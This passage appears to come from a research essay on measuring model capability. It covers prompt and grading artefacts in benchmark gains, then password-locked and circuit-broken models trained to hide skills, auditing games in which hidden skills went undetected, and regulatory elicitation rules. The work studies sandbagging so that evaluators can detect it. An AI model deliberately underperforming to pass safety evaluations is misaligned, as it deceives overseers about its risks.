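Liu and colleagues' experiments help address this objection because they tested models with several prompt templates, both before and after training. They first gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question. Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often when the template introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer when given the question without a template.

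The template also had a large effect on Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy. These scores are percentages under greedy decoding, and the average covers five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation template from DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
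| Question only | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

With Qwen's own template, the 7B model scored 50.6% on MATH-500, close to the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. Karan and Du started from a similar 49.6% and reached 69.0% just by lowering the temperature.

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under three of these prompts. With suitable training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. The apparent gain was about 32 points with the DeepSeek template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with the bare question. Liu and colleagues concluded that the template had destroyed an ability which training then rebuilt. At least for this model, this is evidence against the idea that a better prompt would raise the scores of trained and untrained models equally.

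They suspect that Qwen's developers trained the base models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt closest to their training data. They also trained Llama 3.2 3B further on joined questions and answers, and it then scored 0.6% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning with the DeepSeek template raised this to 50.0%. They give no score for that model on bare questions, so some of the 49-point gain may again come from the model adapting to the template.

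Even meaningless text can improve on Qwen's template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that placeholder Latin raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards had. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the Latin text helped, but they couldn't reproduce the full gain. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so training on it can only have strengthened something the model already did.

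Some of the gain from better prompts may come from memorization. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 29.2% of MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only the first 40% of each question. The score with the better prompt is still the right baseline for measuring a training gain, since the trained model starts with the same memorized material, but it overstates how well the model would do on new problems.

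### Seeds, temperature and length limits

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds, which determine which tokens are sampled. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on the two smallest tests, one of which was AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

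They recommend averaging at least 30 runs on tests this small. Averaging reduces the randomness from sampling the model's answers, but a test of 30 problems still covers little of mathematics.

These effects can inflate the trained model's score as well as lower the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested four models that other groups had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model already trained on the reasoning of a much larger one. On AIME 2024, OpenRS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 29.7%, DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 37.0%, FastCuRL from 43.1% to 36.3%, and II-Thought from 34.2% to 32.0%. Only DeepScaleR and FastCuRL were significantly better than their starting model on many of the tests.

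The limit on output length matters just as much for models that reason at length. In Liu and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 22.0% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 41.5% with 8,000. Their own trained 1.5B model averaged 42.1% with 3,000 tokens, which is almost double the DeepSeek model's score at that limit but about the same as its score at 8,000. Liu and colleagues used the shorter limit because Qwen2.5-Math can handle only about 4,000 tokens, and they report the DeepSeek model's scores at both limits.

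### A score of 0 out of 200

The largest difference between baselines comes from *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026). Strozzi studied whether small models could learn to follow written procedures, such as five steps for spotting a logical fallacy. He fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on 353 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.7, then tested them on 200 new tasks, with and without the relevant procedure in the prompt.

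A script marked 167 of the 200 tasks by looking for a line beginning "ANSWER:", and a language model judged the other 33. Under this strict marking, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning. Strozzi read some of its responses and found correct reasoning without the required line. He then had the language model, which accepts an answer in any form, judge every task.

| Marking and prompt | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
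|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, task only | 0.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Strict, with procedure | 0.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Tolerant, task only | 85.0 | 92.0 | 7.0 |
| Tolerant, with procedure | 84.0 | 98.5 | 14.5 |

Strozzi distinguishes three things that a gain under strict marking can contain:

- the model has learned to write the required line;
- it reasons more reliably when it has to give a structured answer;
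- it has learned to apply the procedure.

Tolerant marking removes most of the gain that comes from learning the answer format. Strozzi also compared the gains from fine-tuning with and without the procedure in the prompt, since learning the format alone should raise both scores equally. With the procedure, the gain was 7.0 points larger for the 0.8B model, 4.0 for the 2B model and 7.5 for the 4B model. He takes this as evidence that fine-tuning taught the models to use procedures, but he doesn't estimate how much of the whole gain each cause explains, because following the steps may itself make a model check its reasoning.

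The evidence for this third part is moderate. Each result comes from one training run, and Strozzi didn't test whether fine-tuning on 353 general examples would produce the same pattern. Claude Opus also wrote the tasks and the training examples and judged the responses. GPT-5.4 agreed with at least 93% of its judgements, but the tasks might still suit models trained on Opus's writing.

The missing line doesn't fully explain the zero either. The other 33 tasks didn't require it, and a model that gets 85% right should have passed about 28 of them. The smaller models scored 62.5% and 68.5% under the same strict marking without the procedure, so they usually wrote the line. The tolerant scores for the untrained models also come from new runs, not from re-marking the original responses. Something else may have gone wrong in the first run of the 4B model, but whatever the cause, the 0% didn't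 measure the model's reasoning.

Strict marking also produced a false ranking. With the procedure in the prompt, the fine-tuned 2B model scored 82.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a much stronger model that had not been trained on the format, scored 80.0%. Under tolerant marking, Haiku scored 98.5% and the 2B model 91.5%. Strozzi had earlier reported that the small model overtook Haiku, but later withdrew that conclusion.

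### A comparison that favours the base models

Evaluating the base model more leniently than the trained one can also make training look harmful. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. These are some of its pass@20 results on GSM8K, in per cent.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
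|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples in the prompt, while base models can already reason without them. But they tested the two groups differently. For the base models, they used Wang and Zhou's method of starting from different first tokens, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the answer from the output. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, a tuned model's 20 attempts are nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one attempt.

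Without examples, the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored lower on school mathematics than the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. With eight examples, it gained 28 points. Kimi K2 could almost certainly do the arithmetic, so the tuned model has an elicitation gap, probably because the zero-shot procedure lost many of its correct answers.

Using a small model to extract answers is a sensible way to score base models, which haven't been trained to follow answer formats. Munjal and colleagues also withheld the question from the small model so that it couldn't easily solve the problem itself. A fair comparison would use the same extraction and sampling for the base and post-trained versions, but the researchers leave matching the sampling to future work.

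Changing only the grading script changed their MATH-500 results considerably. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one script and 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi K2, which version scored higher depended on the script. Some of the results on medical calculations are also doubtful, because the base versions of two unrelated 3B models have identical scores in six of seven categories.

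### Gains that survive a fair baseline

Learning a format is still a benefit of training. A program that reads the line after "ANSWER:" gets nothing from a model that omits that label, however good its reasoning. Most users won't try several templates or run a second model to find the answer. For them, Strozzi's fine-tuning did make an unusable model usable, but it is a mistake to describe that change as better reasoning.

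Training can also raise scores by making a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained, because most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* lists this among the reasons reported gains are unreliable.

Some gains remain after these corrections. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 base models produced statistically significant improvements under their standard procedure, although ordinary instruction tuning often did as well or better. The improvements on AIME 2024 didn't carry over to AIME 2025, which suggests the methods had adapted to older problems. Fine-tuning on the written reasoning of larger models gave more consistent gains, including on AIME 2025, but it adds knowledge from those larger models.

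Liu and colleagues' 7B model still gained 13.2 points on average when measured from its best untrained score. Its untrained AIME score is printed as 0.2%, but the published average implies it was 20.0%. If so, more than a third of the gain came from solving seven more AIME problems. Without AIME, the average gain is 10.8 points. Zhang and colleagues used separate questions to choose which version of their trained Qwen3-4B to test, so its lead over the base model on AIME didn't come from picking the version that happened to do best there.

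A gain in accuracy on the first attempt doesn't show whether the model can solve new kinds of problem. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) reports that in mathematics the base model caught up with the post-trained model once both had enough attempts, as Zhang and colleagues found on AIME. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model increased the range of problems it could solve, whereas applying it after fine-tuning improved first attempts but lowered the share of problems solved within 32 attempts.

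## Models trained to hide a skill: a test with a known answer

Nobody knows how well XGLM or Qwen3-8B-Base could do under an ideal procedure, so an evaluator who raises their scores can't tell how much ability is still hidden. AI safety researchers avoid this problem by training a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then trying to recover the skill without the password. The model's score with the password shows how much skill there was to recover. These researchers mainly worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation, but the same test shows how reliable elicitation methods are.

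### How researchers lock a skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the design. They fine-tune a capable model on two sets of examples. In one set, the password surrounds the question and the target is a strong model's answer. In the other, there is no password and the target is a much weaker model's answer. For programming problems, they trained a Deepseek model with seven billion parameters to answer as badly as the one-billion-parameter Pythia-1B unless it saw the password. The success of any method is then

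share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with its password and 65% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. This restriction is close to the rule that an elicitation gap excludes added knowledge of the task. With a password-locked model, the researchers know that such a prompt exists.

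On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstration quality also mattered, as scores often stayed far below the level reached with the password when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely produces a correct solution to reward.

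### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark and programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They also built a lock that is harder to break through circuit-breaking, which trains the model's hidden states, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent.

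On the multiple-choice questions, showing the model solved examples and starting its answer for it each recovered the skill from ordinary locked models, and combining methods worked better still. Circuit-broken models were harder to unlock, but combinations still worked fairly well. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it.

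*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reran several of these methods on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without the password. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

| Method | Base, password lock | Instruct, password lock | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, circuit-broken |
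|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

An evaluator who gave the circuit-broken base model only solved examples would conclude that it knew almost nothing about the subject. Starting the model's answer for it raised the score by 34 points. No method in the table raised the circuit-broken instruct model's score by much.

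Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on the ordinary locks, which seems to contradict Hofstätter and colleagues' advice. The likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments. In *Activation Flow* (2026), fine-tuning with 40 correct labels raised the average accuracy of six locked models on ARC-Easy from 5% to 88%. The honest models averaged 92%, so fine-tuning recovered about 95% of the gap. Fine-tuning therefore works best only if the evaluator has enough correct answers to train on.

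### Why the verdict on steering changed

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Hofstätter and colleagues found that it failed to recover the locked skills. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried another form of steering on eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. On two of Hofstätter and colleagues' locked Mistral models, it recovered 94% and 99%, but on their Gemma model it recovered only 44%. In the model Le and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy barely changed until the change to the hidden states passed a threshold, which would explain why weaker steering had no effect.

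However, Le and colleagues took their target values from the same models running with the password, and an evaluator who had the password wouldn't need the method. When they didn't use the password, recovery on hazardous-knowledge questions was only about 28%. *Activation Flow* is stronger evidence that steering can work, because its method needs only correct labels and the locked model's own hidden states. It reached 85% on ARC-Easy, three points below fine-tuning.

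Le and colleagues' method failed on a circuit-broken model that they built themselves. It recovered −11% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the skill, since it scored within four points of its original level when given the password. A failed attempt at elicitation, even with fine-tuning, therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill.

The result also depended on how the model's answers were read. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share recovered in coherent answers was 35%. Probabilities can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't express, as they did in the grammar tests, but here they would overstate how useful the model was.

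### A lock is not an output bias

These recovery rates don't carry over directly to the base models and translation models of the earlier cases. Those models hadn't been trained to switch a skill off. They copied the source sentence, stopped too early or continued the question because such text was probable. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately excluded such failures. Their weak model often made no meaningful attempt at the task, so they first trained it to make one, then trained the locked model to imitate its attempts. The password lock is therefore a test of whether a method can turn bad answers into good ones, but much of the elicitation gap in base models comes from not answering at all.

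Greenblatt and colleagues list other differences. A lock can be a simple rule, while whether a naturally hidden skill appears may depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained the strong behaviour directly, which may make it easier to bring back. In a small experiment with toy models, they trained the lock in from the start instead of adding it by fine-tuning, and unlocking took two to four times as much data.

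A method that recovers a skill hidden in one artificial way may not work on a skill hidden in another. Le and colleagues fitted their method to models whose prompt told them to answer wrongly, then applied it to models with a trained lock. It recovered about 0%, although it worked almost perfectly when fitted to the same kind of hiding it was tested on. I therefore treat success on a password lock as weak evidence that a method will work on a natural output bias.

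### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also add a skill the model never had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same zero-shot score, and that training can raise the score in both cases. It proposes to distinguish the two cases by measuring how many bits of information about the task the model absorbs during training.

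A rough version of this argument supports the ARC-Easy result. One four-option label carries at most two bits, so 40 labels carry at most 80. That is enough to train a model to stop answering wrongly, but far too little to teach it school science. The locked score of 5% also suggests hidden knowledge. It is well below chance, so unless the models often failed to choose any option, they must have recognised the right answers in order to avoid them.

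A better-disguised model gives no such clue. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid a skill, and another team tried to identify them. One of the models hiding a skill, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless given its password. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them. Prompting misled the second team badly, because various prompts helped the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model more than they helped Cedar, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score.

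Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both hiding models, and it took one of them, Oak, beyond that level. Oak hid its skill at hacking exercises. Its password added 13 points, while later tests showed that one demonstration added about 35. The extra 22 or so points can't have come from the skill that the password unlocked. Either the demonstration taught Oak something about the exercises, or Oak had an ordinary elicitation gap that remained even with the password. The 35-point gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the team kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation itself.

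Honest models improved as well. One gained ten points on GPQA, and most of the models came close to 100% at tic-tac-toe after a single demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The demonstration had simply taught the model those moves, but the gain would look like a large hidden skill to an evaluator who saw only the scores.

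### Elicitation without correct answers

One way to avoid teaching the answers is to train the model on labels it has produced itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with base versions of Llama. The model had to mark statements as true or false, for example whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. A search procedure looked for the set of labels D with the highest score

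U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ its label and α a weight. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that they all express one concept. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found.

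The models reached 77.0% accuracy on GSM8K solutions, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Zero-shot prompting had often done no better than guessing on these tasks. The researchers supplied the task description and the rule about contradictions but no correct labels, so the models must already have been able to judge most of the statements. This is much better evidence of a hidden ability than a gain from ordinary fine-tuning.

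The method fails when the concept isn't salient, meaning that the model wouldn't naturally use it to sort the examples. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only which poem was better. It did no better than guessing. Such a model can surely spot the word "sun", so the failure doesn't show that it lacked the skill. It had no way to know what the researchers meant by "better". A few labelled pairs would probably have shown it, without teaching it anything about reading poems. Solved examples in a translation prompt help in a similar way when they show the model which language to write.

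Elicitation can also pick out a more salient concept instead of the right one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added distracting features to GSM8K statements. A feature related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points, while a difference in grammatical tense changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than two points. Most methods labelled the examples by the most salient feature, whatever the prompt asked for. An evaluator therefore needs at least a few trusted answers to check that the model has picked out the right concept.

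### What a low score has to survive

Weak elicitation becomes a safety problem when evaluators could judge a model safe because of a low score. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what providers should do about this. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

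Providers who sign the Code commit themselves to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The methods it lists include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computation at test time. At a minimum, evaluators must match what the relevant malicious users could achieve and the way in which people are expected to use the model. They also need:

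- suitable access to the model, which may include its activations, its raw output scores and a version with the fewest safeguards;
- enough time, with 20 business days given as appropriate for most evaluations;
- enough computation for long runs and repeats;
- engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score.

The last requirement should catch results like the 0 out of 200 that Strozzi got from a model whose reasoning was mostly correct.

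These rules include abilities that the elicitation gap leaves out. If a malicious user could add a search tool or a reward model, the risk estimate should include the ability it adds. It should also include skills the user could teach the model. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, so for an open model it hardly matters whether one demonstration revealed a skill or taught it. The difference matters more for a model that outsiders can only prompt.

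Under the UK AI Security Institute's protocol, evaluators also match their methods to the skills and resources of particular malicious users. Its checklist covers choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of the tuning, fixing obvious failures and reporting negative results. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 20 would.

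METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, designed its example evaluation protocol to avoid being overly conservative. The protocol includes elicitation guidelines for estimating capabilities when there may be an elicitation gap. But METR also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model by wrongly dismissing real failures as spurious.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight developers report doing for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 scores in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 is a reasonable measure of risk if a malicious user could tell which of the five attempts had succeeded.

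The Code also lets a provider skip independent external evaluation of a new model that counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a small margin, on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. Cedar shows the danger, because a model trained to imitate a weaker one could meet this condition while hiding much greater ability. The Code also requires a safety margin for measurement error and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. But the team that examined Cedar had 160 hours of work to look for such grounds before it was allowed to train the models, and it concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five fit for deployment.
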